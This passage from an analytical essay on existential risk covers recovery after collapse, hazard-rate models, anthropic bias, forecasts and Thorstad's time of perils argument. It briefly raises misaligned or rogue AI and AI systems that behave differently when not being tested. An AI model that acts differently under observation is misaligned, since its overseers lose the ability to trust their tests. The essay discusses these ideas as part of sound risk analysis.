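There is least evidence about industry, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Rodriguez argues that this is little evidence of how rare the necessary conditions are, since British methods spread around the world before anyone else could develop their own. Some economic historians think Song China came close in the eleventh century, when it had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and educated inventors.

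Rodriguez models the wait between the start of farming and an industrial revolution as random, averaging 10,000 years, or 90,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She guesses that leftover tools, books and skills would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic assumptions. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would be unlikely to wipe people out in that time, so she puts the odds of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

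These odds are less reassuring than they look, because they measure only the chance that nothing natural kills everyone before industry returns. They depend on the assumption that industry would eventually return, which is the point in dispute.

Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds up typical times for three transitions (2,000 years to settled farming, 2,500 to a complex pre-industrial state and 500 to industry). He doesn't account for ruins and libraries speeding up recovery, which explains much of the gap between his central figure and Rodriguez's. He thinks people would probably get back to a pre-industrial level, and calls anything beyond that "quite uncertain".

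The value of ruins and libraries is hard to judge. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries and didn't work out how to make concrete that way again until 1824. Rodriguez replies that the Romans' successors had no equivalent of modern libraries. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate, and she counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Surviving books would help people who still read the language and want what the books describe.

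Fuel is a separate worry, because people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. In an essay for *Aeon*, Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation called *The Knowledge*, asks whether people without readily mined coal would ever get to test wasteful early steam engines, and whether they could go straight to better engines without that practice. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reprints the passage.

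Electricity would be easier to supply than heat, because wind and water can turn a generator, while smelting iron and making glass or concrete take very high temperatures that are hard to reach with concentrated sunlight. In an extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell writes that there are "few good options but to burn stuff". The fuel could be charcoal, and Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, gives Brazil as an example of a country that already makes iron this way. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports Dartnell's conclusion as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

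Rodriguez is more optimistic, because a lot of coal still lies near the surface. In 2018 one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850. But the mine relies on enormous machines and railways, so its output doesn't show how fast people with hand tools could dig coal. It is also in Wyoming, which is little use to survivors in the Southern Hemisphere, although Australia has surface coal too.

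A Happier World's summary of MacAskill's chapter says that 80 million survivors would probably re-industrialise, but would find it incredibly hard if easily accessible coal had run out. It gives this as another reason to close coal plants now. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a sceptical post, repeats a suggestion that charcoal might replace coal but leaves open whether it could. Nobody seems to have tested whether charcoal could support a whole economy, or how much forest that would need. Metals might be easier to get than they were the first time, because the ruins of cities would be full of refined steel and copper.

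### What past disasters can show

No known disaster has killed more than a fifth of the world's people. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* gives one popular estimate that Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than 10%, compared with 2.6% for the Second World War. So the historical cases writers use are all much smaller than the catastrophes in question, and each has its own weakness as a guide to recovery.

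The Black Death did little lasting harm to Europe's economic and technological development. But it left fields, tools and buildings intact, and most survivors already knew how to farm.

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. Within days the city had a limited rail service and working water pumps, and within a decade its population was back to its earlier level. Hiroshima could get food, engineers and spare parts from the rest of Japan, but after a global collapse there would be no unaffected region to send help.

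Rome's slow recovery is a discouraging example but a poor guide, because it concerns only one city. After its collapse, Rome did not regain its peak population of about a million until the 1930s, some 1,400 years later. People elsewhere went on farming, trading and copying books, and by the time Rome caught up, the world was far richer than the empire had ever been.

The broadest recent study of such cases is *Goliath's Curse* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp, which draws on the history of more than 300 states, according to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026). Kemp argues that inequality and concentrated power weakened these states until an outside shock made them collapse, and that collapse usually benefited most of the population. He says people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome.

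Kemp expects the next collapse to differ from earlier ones. In an interview, *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he says that elites fighting to keep their power now have nuclear weapons. He adds that people used to be able to return to farming or hunting when a state failed, but most people today depend on the state. His publisher, Penguin, says a future collapse is likely to be "global, swift and irreversible".

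Kemp's reasons support his first two claims about a collapse better than his third, that it would be irreversible. If most people can't feed themselves, billions may die, but the minority who can would be enough to rebuild civilisation. Kemp and Rodriguez could agree about how terrible a collapse would be for those who lived through it and still disagree about whether civilisation would recover within a thousand years. To support his third claim, Kemp would need to identify a lasting obstacle to recovery, such as a ruined climate or a shortage of fuel.

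### Going through the danger again

A war or pandemic that leaves millions of survivors in several regions probably isn't irrecoverable, unless the climate also prevents farming. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, also thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse with no recovery are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since these might be much worse than today's.

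There is little evidence on that question. *The people's history of collapse*, a 2025 review of Kemp's book, says that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. If so, a recovery led by whoever seized the food stores could produce states that are unpleasant and prone to collapse. But small farming communities with no overlord might equally develop into better societies, as Kemp thinks some did.

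Recovery would not make a civilisation safe, even with decent politics. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the point at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. By that definition, a recovered civilisation is back at the start of the dangerous period and has to go through it again.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each passage through the period has a 70% chance of ending in lasting safety, a 10% chance of ending in extinction or something equally final, and a 20% chance of ending in a collapse, and that people recover from 90% of collapses. The chance that humanity eventually reaches safety, counting every later attempt, is

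$$\frac{0.7}{1 - 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.85$$

Just after a collapse, the chance of reaching safety is 90% of what it was before, or 77%. The collapse has lowered the chance by a tenth, entirely because civilisation might never recover. Now suppose that every passage after the first is harder, with a 50% chance of safety, a 20% chance of a final catastrophe and a 30% chance of another collapse. The chance of reaching safety is then 82% before the first collapse and 62% after it, so the collapse lowers the chance by a quarter, even though recovery is as likely as in the first case.

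Later attempts to get through the acute risk period could well be harder. Wiblin and Harris's interview raises the possibility that a society rebuilding on coal would add a second round of warming to the first, and might lack the industrial base to make solar panels or nuclear reactors in time. Rodriguez thinks there is enough fossil fuel for at least one more attempt and perhaps several, but doubts there is enough for a tenth. Libraries that preserved instructions for making fertiliser would also preserve instructions for making weapons, so people might regain those weapons before they had stable governments.

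There are also reasons to expect the next attempt to go better. People rebuilding would have old wind turbines and solar panels to study, and a culture that remembered a nuclear war might refuse to build nuclear weapons again. That memory could still be strong if rebuilding took a century or two, but Jehn estimates it would take 5,000 years, which is about as long as the time since the first pyramids were built.

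## How low must the risk fall, and could anyone tell that it had?

Getting through the dangerous period, on the first attempt or a later one, would lower the risk but not eliminate it. Whether the remaining risk is low enough depends on how long it has to stay at that level.

### Falling risk and finite risk

The hazard rate *h*(*t*) is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time *t*, given that none has happened yet. Actuaries use the same quantity for human deaths, in a field that *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) traces back to John Graunt's life table of 1662. If *S*(*T*) is the probability of reaching time *T* without a catastrophe, then

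$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The integral is the total hazard up to time *T*. If the rate is a constant *h* above zero, the total is *hT*, which grows without limit, so the chance of survival shrinks towards zero and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the total hazard over all time is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take this to mean, roughly, that the world must be on track to grow ever safer. Statisticians call the chance of never failing the cure fraction.

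A risk can fall for ever and still fall too slowly. Here are three invented worlds, with the chance that each survives for a given time:

| Risk in each century | 1 century | 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 10%, halving every century | 90% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by the number of the century | 90% | 59% | 37% | 0 |

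The world with a constant 0.1% risk per century lasts 1,000 centuries on average. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves every century, nearly all of the danger comes early. *Survival Strategies* (2008) converts such an endless series of shrinking risks into an equally dangerous period at the starting risk. Here that period is roughly two centuries at 10%, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

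In the remaining world, the risk in successive centuries is 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, falling to 0.1% by the hundredth. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

That certainty matters less than it seems, because this world would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ centuries for its chance of survival to drop below 1%, which is hundreds of billions of times the present age of the universe. For the first 200 centuries or so, the world with a constant 0.1% risk is also more likely to have survived than the one with an 81% chance of lasting for ever. Whether the total hazard is finite determines only whether a world has any chance of lasting for ever. For most purposes, it is more useful to measure the risk over a fixed period. Keeping the total risk below 10% requires a constant risk per century of about 0.1% over 100 centuries, 1 in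 100,000 over a million years, and 1 in 100 million over a billion years. If MIRI's stable period lasted two centuries, a risk of 0.5% a century would hold the total to 1%.

Ord's existential security concerns the total risk over time, or the area under the hazard curve. He writes of a risk budget that humanity has to spread over its entire future. In his example, the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth every century, which leaves a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already existed.

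Ending the acute risk period, by contrast, only requires the current risk to fall. In a world that faces a 10% risk every century, removing this century's risk would still leave the chance of lasting forever at zero if the risk then returned to 10% per century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that focusing on cumulative risk instead of risk per period is one of the errors that have inflated estimates of the value of reducing risk.

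Total risk can keep falling even if no individual part becomes more reliable. *Survival Strategies* considers data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of surviving each year. A single drive is certain to fail eventually. But if the owner keeps one more working copy each year, all in independent places, the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever. This result depends on the copies not all failing for the same reason, as it does for scattered groups of survivors after a collapse.

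### The risk of waiting and the risk of crossing

A hazard curve suits dangers that last as long as some condition does, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* calls these state risks. They accumulate over time, so an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. Step risks, which Ord calls transition risks, come from changing to a new condition and generally don't depend on how long the change takes. The entry credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

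If *x* is the chance that a transition goes fatally wrong, the chance of surviving both kinds of risk is

$$S(T) = (1-x)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The factor 1 − *x* appears once, however long the future turns out to be.

The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest transition risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient who survives the operation no longer faces its risk. If AI is like this, the danger ends by itself for those who survive the transition, and their survival is good evidence that it has ended.

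But a transition can leave a state risk behind. Physicists built the first nuclear weapons within a few years, and nuclear weapons have been a danger ever since. The possibility that the first superintelligent systems turn out to be unaligned is mostly a transition risk. The possibility that some later group builds an unaligned one, or uses AI to design a pathogen, is a state risk that lasts until somebody removes it. Someone who says the acute period is over because the first systems behaved well has accounted for *x* but ignored *h*. Bostrom also concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a long series of advances and deployments. In that case *x* is spread over many years, and people living through them would have trouble saying when the transition was finished.

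There could also be more than one operation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model in which each dangerous technology is another round of Russian roulette. Surviving one round does not change the danger of later rounds, so lasting survival requires the rounds to stop or their risks to shrink fast enough.

The two kinds of risk pull in opposite directions on timing, because waiting gives people longer to make the transition safe but exposes them to the state risk in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, works out when to stop waiting. Suppose safety research shrinks the chance of failure at a rate λ per year while the background hazard stays at *r*. Waiting stops paying when

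$$x = \frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, humanity should go ahead with the technology once the chance of failure falls to about 1%. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would go ahead at about 9%. So an actor that fears for its own survival goes ahead too early by humanity's standards, even if everyone agrees about how dangerous the technology is.

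According to *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he judged the state risks of waiting to be low relative to the step risk from AI, which favours waiting. The analysis in his 2026 paper often favours a shorter wait because it includes only the interests of people alive now, for whom ageing and disease are part of the background hazard.

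### When nobody knows the rate

These calculations treat the hazard as known. Suppose instead that someone puts 90% credence in a constant risk of 10% a century and 10% credence in a constant risk of 0.01%. Their estimate for the first century is about 9%. Applying 9% to every century would give a 1 in 12,500 chance of surviving 100 centuries, but the right answer is about 10%:

$$0.9 \times 0.9^{100} + 0.1 \times 0.9999^{100} \approx 0.00002 + 0.099 \approx 0.10$$

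Almost all of it comes from the safer case, because a world that faces a 10% risk of catastrophe each century has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

If ten centuries pass without a catastrophe, this person's credence in the safer case should rise from 10% to 24%, and their estimate of the next century's risk should fall from 9% to 7.6%. After fifty such centuries, their credence should reach 96% and their estimate should be below 0.5%. The world has not become safer, because both of the rates they were considering are constant. Only the evidence about which rate is real has changed. If they spread their credence smoothly over many constant rates, their estimate can even decline in the same pattern as 10% divided by the number of the century.

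A falling estimate of risk can mean that people have removed a danger, or that the danger was always smaller than they feared. Only the first is the end of an acute risk period, because in the second case the risk was never very acute.

The comfort some people take from this arithmetic depends entirely on the 10% credence in safety, which is why uncertainty raises the chance of a long future so far above the naive figure. Someone with only 1% credence in safety would get a 1% chance of surviving 100 centuries.

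### What a quiet record can show

People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years. If the yearly hazard had been a constant *h*, the chance of eighty years without a catastrophe would be *e*^(−80*h*). This chance is 5% when *h* ≈ 3.7%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only hazards above that level. At a hazard of 3.7% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be 98%.

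Below the limit, the record barely helps distinguish one level of risk from another. Someone who in 1945 thought yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about 52 to 48. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% *per century* in the same way would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

For natural dangers, the record is that long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) ask how likely our species would have been to survive its 200,000 years or more at different rates of natural extinction. The chance would be less than one in a million at a yearly rate above 1 in 14,000, and less than one in ten at a rate above 1 in 87,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the one-in-ten threshold gives a limit of 1 in 870,000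 a year, or a little over 0.01% a century. The method covers natural dangers nobody has thought of, since those would have threatened our ancestors too. If the rate has varied, the limit applies to its average.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that humanity's long survival offers no such guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological warfare. The fossil record is also limited evidence for anyone who counts more than extinction as an existential catastrophe. It shows that natural disasters did not exterminate small bands of hunter-gatherers, but not how often such disasters would permanently cripple an industrial civilisation, because none existed until recently.

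### Does survival bias the evidence?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that records of past disasters understate the danger, because nobody can look back on humanity's extinction. Suppose 1,000 Earths each have a 50% chance per million years of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. After a million years, about 500 Earths will have had no eruption, and about 50 will have had one that people survived. Only one in eleven of the inhabited Earths then has an eruption in its past, so the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate from their histories. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

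Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the survivors have left out a piece of evidence, namely that they are still there. At a 50% chance of eruption, life would get through ten such periods only 0.25% of the time. At a chance of one in eleven it would do so 43% of the time. Long survival therefore favours the lower rate, and Thomas shows that this cancels the bias. If each period has a chance *p* of an eruption and life survives each eruption with chance *q*, the probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all survived, is

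$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,q^k$$

The last factor does not contain *p*, so the rate that best fits the evidence is still the observed frequency, *k*/*n*, whatever the value of *q*. The generalised model in *Anthropic Shadow* contains the same expression.

Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and is in no danger herself. Unlike an Earthling, she could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But she and the Earthling have the same facts, and it would be strange if they had to draw different conclusions about volcanoes.

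Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the bias. In their model where a single chance step, such as the origin of language, turns early humans into observers, the correction raises their limits by less than a factor of two. Our survival so far stops being evidence only if becoming an observer takes a fixed time nearly as long as our whole history, which they find implausible. If Thomas's argument is right, no correction is needed even then, because surviving that long is evidence of a low rate.

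Thomas's argument seems stronger, though he expects people to contest its premise that our confidence in a chance event should match the event's known chance, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. The dispute matters little for human-made dangers, because eighty years is too short a record to be very informative under either view. It does not arise for permanent dictatorship or disempowerment, which leave people alive to notice.

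### Near misses

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide more data. *Stable and Unstable Risks*, a forum post, observes that nuclear deterrence has several times depended on details of policy, technical errors or one officer's decision, as it did aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. The hazard rate is the rate of such incidents multiplied by the chance that one leads to an existential catastrophe.

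Suppose, for illustration, that five incidents in the past eighty years could have ended in an irrecoverable catastrophe. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the risk is about 0.6% a century. If each had a 1 in 50 chance, it is about 12%. Historians can improve the count of incidents, but the chance per incident is much harder to estimate because none of them ended in catastrophe. At 95% confidence, five incidents without a catastrophe rule out only a chance above 45% per incident.

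People also read the same incident in opposite ways. Arkhipov's refusal shows both that two officers were ready to fire and that something stopped them. The incident's significance depends on how many other things would still have had to go wrong, including whether a single torpedo would have led to full nuclear war and whether the world could have recovered from that war. Working out those steps is probably more informative than adding another incident to the list.

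Near misses are more useful for detecting change, because half a century without an extinction would be almost no evidence that the risk had fallen. If near misses occur at a rate of five in eighty years, the chance of going 48 years without one is about 5%, so half a century without one would be fair evidence that they had become rarer. But governments can keep incidents secret for decades, so an apparent lull may only mean that the records have not been released.

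### Forecasts

Since the record is so uninformative, most estimates of total risk are judgments. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, more than all other risks combined, and the risk from all natural causes together at one in 10,000. He meant these figures to be right only to within an order of magnitude, and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

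In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, exchanged arguments for several months. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. The discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now best read as a record of views at the time. The institute's 2025 check of the early results showed that superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it that July. The experts underestimated the pace of AI less than the superforecasters did, but this does not show that they were right about extinction.

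Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the survey covered only AI, while Ord counts every kind of existential catastrophe and the tournament covered extinction from any cause.

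Even Ord's figure, the highest of them, equals a constant risk of about 0.18% a year. That is a twentieth of the lowest rate that eighty years without a catastrophe can rule out, so the record fits all of these forecasts about equally well. Forecasters also can't build a track record on extinction as they do on elections. If the same people halved their estimates in 2040, we would need to know whether they were responding to a change in the world or had simply got used to the danger.

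### Removed causes

Research on asteroids offers an example of a better kind of evidence. Geologists can estimate the danger from old craters, but that record is sparse and eroding. Ćirković and colleagues note that direct searches for near-Earth objects now matter more than counting craters. These searches look for the objects that would cause the next impact. If astronomers have found nearly all the large ones and none is on course to hit Earth, people can be confident about the coming century without waiting to see what happens. Ćirković and colleagues leave a faint possibility that searches have missed a population of large, dark objects, and old craters still help in estimating that risk.

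The same approach would work for some human-made dangers. Suppose the risk from dangerous AI is 0.2% a year, governments take control of the facilities needed to build it, and thirty years pass without a catastrophe. There would have been a 94% chance of this even if the controls had done nothing, so it is almost no evidence that they worked. Now suppose that inspectors would have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret project if one existed. They would have about a 3% chance of missing it for ten years in a row, so ten years of finding nothing cut the odds that one exists by a factor of about 35. This assumes that each year's inspection is a fresh chance to find it. If the builders have a hiding place that inspectors never visit, ten years of finding nothing are no stronger evidence than one.

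Removing the cause of a risk means different things for different dangers. Inspectors can count missiles and large data centres, but they cannot count copies of a recipe for a pathogen. Evidence that the risk from the pathogen had fallen would therefore have to come from defences that work even when someone uses the recipe. For AI systems already in use, people would need good reason to think that the systems are aligned. Tests could provide some evidence of this, if the systems behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

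Evidence of this kind can support the claim that an immediate danger has passed. Existential security also requires that the causes of the danger do not return and that no new ones replace them. Inspecting the present cannot establish this. A perfect inspection of the world in 1935 would have found no nuclear weapons and no factory able to make the material for one, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

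## Is there good reason to think the danger is temporary?

Present conditions can't show that risk will stay low, so anyone who expects the danger to pass for good has to name something that will lower the risk and keep it low. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that risk will soon fall and stay low. Many people who work on existential risk believe some version of this hypothesis, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that it has mostly been asserted without much defence.

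### How high risk shrinks the future

The main challenge comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

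$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The last step follows from calling the sum in brackets *S*. Multiplying *S* by 1 − *r* removes its first term, so (1 − *r*)*S* = *S* − (1 − *r*), which gives *S* = (1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth 4*v* at a risk of 20% a century and 999*v* at 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks alone. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If they survive, they get *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

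$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Harris, in *Summary*, explains the intuition that when the risk is high, the future is likely to be short, and when it is low, halving it removes only a little risk. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than *v*.

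People often believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20% a century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad challenges this combination. In the simple model, the first belief makes no difference to the second, though people tend to assume that the first supports the second. Under most ways of making the model more realistic, the first belief counts against the second. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05*v*, but taking one point off a 2% risk is worth ten times as much.

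Even if the future improves, reducing this century's risk is worth much less when the risk is high in every century. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the square of its number, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950*v* when the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 4.5*v* when it is 20%. Making the cut permanent doesn't help much either, since if every century is worth *v*, lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in all of them gains five-ninths of *v*.

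### A short peril and a deep, lasting fall

Thorstad thinks the best way to hold both beliefs is to add a time of perils. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level, *s*, for good. The safe period is worth *V*ₛ = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s* to those who reach it. Cutting this century's risk by *f* now gains

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_s$$

The first part is the extra value within the perilous centuries, which is always less than *v*. Nearly all of any large gain comes from the second part, the better chance of reaching safety. With a 20% risk during the peril and a 10% cut this century, the gains are:

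| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

A 10% cut in a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth 10,000*v*, counting this century, so the cut is worth 200*v*. If the peril lasts twenty centuries, humanity must also survive the other nineteen to get most of that value. The chance of that is 1.4%, which reduces the value of the cut to about 3*v*.

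The peril therefore has to be short, because each extra century at 20% removes a fifth of the benefit. The risk also has to fall a long way, because the risk afterwards determines how long the safe period lasts. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but will have a long and happy life if they survive it. They should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did today, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

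The risk also has to stay low. Suppose it drops to 0.01%, but each later century has a one in fifty chance of bringing it back to 20%. The average risk is then about 0.4% a century, and the safe period is worth about 240*v* instead of 9,999*v*. The same cut in this century's risk therefore gains 5*v* instead of 200*v*.

The table covers only actions that lower the risk in a single century. In the same model, ending the perilous period early is worth much more. With a risk of 20% per century during the peril and 0.01% afterwards, the future is worth about 120*v* if the peril lasts twenty centuries and about 1,080*v* if it lasts ten. Shortening it from twenty centuries to ten therefore gains about 960*v*, compared with 3*v* for the one-off cut. Thorstad doubts that anything people can do today would change the risk in distant centuries. If he is wrong, a long peril is a reason to look for ways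 to end it sooner.

### Will people become wise enough?

These calculations show what the hypothesis must be like for reducing risk to be so valuable, but they don't show that it is true. The usual reason for thinking that risk is high now is also a reason to doubt that it will fall. If new technology has made this century dangerous, the more powerful technology of later centuries should make them even more dangerous, unless people become much better at managing it.

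Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should grow dramatically, or how it would bring a quick and very large fall in risk. Ord hopes, for example, that civilisation will become more united. A country with a twentieth of the world's people already bears a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, and a united world would bear all of it, so uniting would make safety at most twenty times as important to whoever decides. Thorstad thinks this is orders of magnitude too little to bring about such a fall in risk. He is also doubtful about patience, because although governments can appoint commissioners to speak for future generations, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

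Thorstad's calculation about unity leaves out rivalry between states. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, one commenter points out that states may pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Uniting them would remove that motive, so it could reduce risk much more than twentyfold. Thorstad's more basic objection still stands, because unity's potential benefits give us no reason to think it is coming.

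Thorstad also considers two other arguments. One is based on space settlement, which he thinks would do little within the next few centuries to protect against engineered disease or misaligned AI. The other is based on growing wealth and relies on the growth model discussed below. In 2022 he concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", but in the later version he concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. His reasons support the later conclusion better, because showing that three arguments for a fall in risk are weak doesn't show that the risk will stay high.

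### Causes that could push the risk towards zero

The researcher Carl Shulman is much more optimistic. Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, says it is quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He lists these causes:

- Wealth and technology protect people from every natural disaster.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats.
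- Advanced technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production shortens supply chains, so industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space limit the damage from any local disaster.
- Aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI, among many other things.
- Advanced technology makes policies stable. AI police systems could enforce a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

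Some of these causes would reduce the risk much more than others. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at only one in 10,000, out of a total of one in six, so eliminating them would hardly change the total. Protection from nuclear winter and simpler supply chains would mainly help survivors recover, which was already likely after most wars. Defences against disease and misaligned AI matter far more, because Ord attributes most of the risk to those two threats. Only the stable policies explain why the risk would stay low after it had fallen, since people could still invent new weapons or let old defences decay.

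Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a robust state, and puts the remaining risk there at around one in a million per century. At that risk the state would last a million centuries on average, so a 50% chance of reaching it gives an expected future of 500,000 centuries. For the expected future to be as short as 100 centuries, the chance of reaching it would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Shulman argues that nobody has grounds to be that confident that humanity will fail to reach safety.

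One critic replied that misaligned AI could still destabilise a world with aligned AI in it, and guessed that this alone might carry a risk of 1% to 5% a century. Shulman answered that a rogue system today could multiply very quickly because so many resources are unused. Once aligned systems were using those resources, perhaps with trillions of systems for every person, a new rogue system would be hopelessly outnumbered. This is a good reply to the worry that a rogue AI could win by growing, but a weaker one if the AI needs only one destructive act. Greater numbers would then help the defenders only if they could detect the act or withstand it.

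The value of the safe period depends greatly on this disagreement. If the risk is one in a million per century, the period is worth about a million times *v*. If the risk is 3%, in the middle of the critic's range, the period is hardly safe and is worth 32*v*.

### Comparing the hypothesis with its rivals

Thorstad has also argued that the hypothesis describes an unusual path, in which risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, will soon drop to almost nothing and will then stay there for ever. Few quantities in nature behave like this. Without a specific argument for such a path, he would think it very unlikely, with a probability of perhaps less than one in a billion.

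A reader of his argument answered that every alternative is surprising too, and compared four of them:

1. Risk is low now, despite the evidence that Ord and others have gathered.
2. Risk has always been high.
3. Risk was low, is now high, and will stay high until it kills everyone.
4. Risk was low, is now high, and will become low again.

Thorstad's argument assumes that risk is high now, which rules out the possibility that it has always been low. Humanity's long survival makes it very unlikely that risk has always been high. The remaining plausible possibilities are that risk jumped recently and will stay high, or that it jumped recently and will later fall. A lack of arguments that it will fall is not an argument that it will stay high. On this view, the most surprising claim is that risk is high now, and both sides already accept it.

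The comparison makes a credence of one in a billion look much too low, but it doesn't show that the time of perils hypothesis is likely. Another participant pointed out that only a small part of the fourth possibility involves a quick, deep and permanent fall in risk. Risk might also oscillate or drift at random, and if large changes are rare, we should expect the present level to persist. The person who made the comparison conceded that leaving out oscillation was a large mistake. Both agreed that risk depends mainly on technology, which is a better guide to future risk than the typical shape of curves.

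### Is a modest credence enough?

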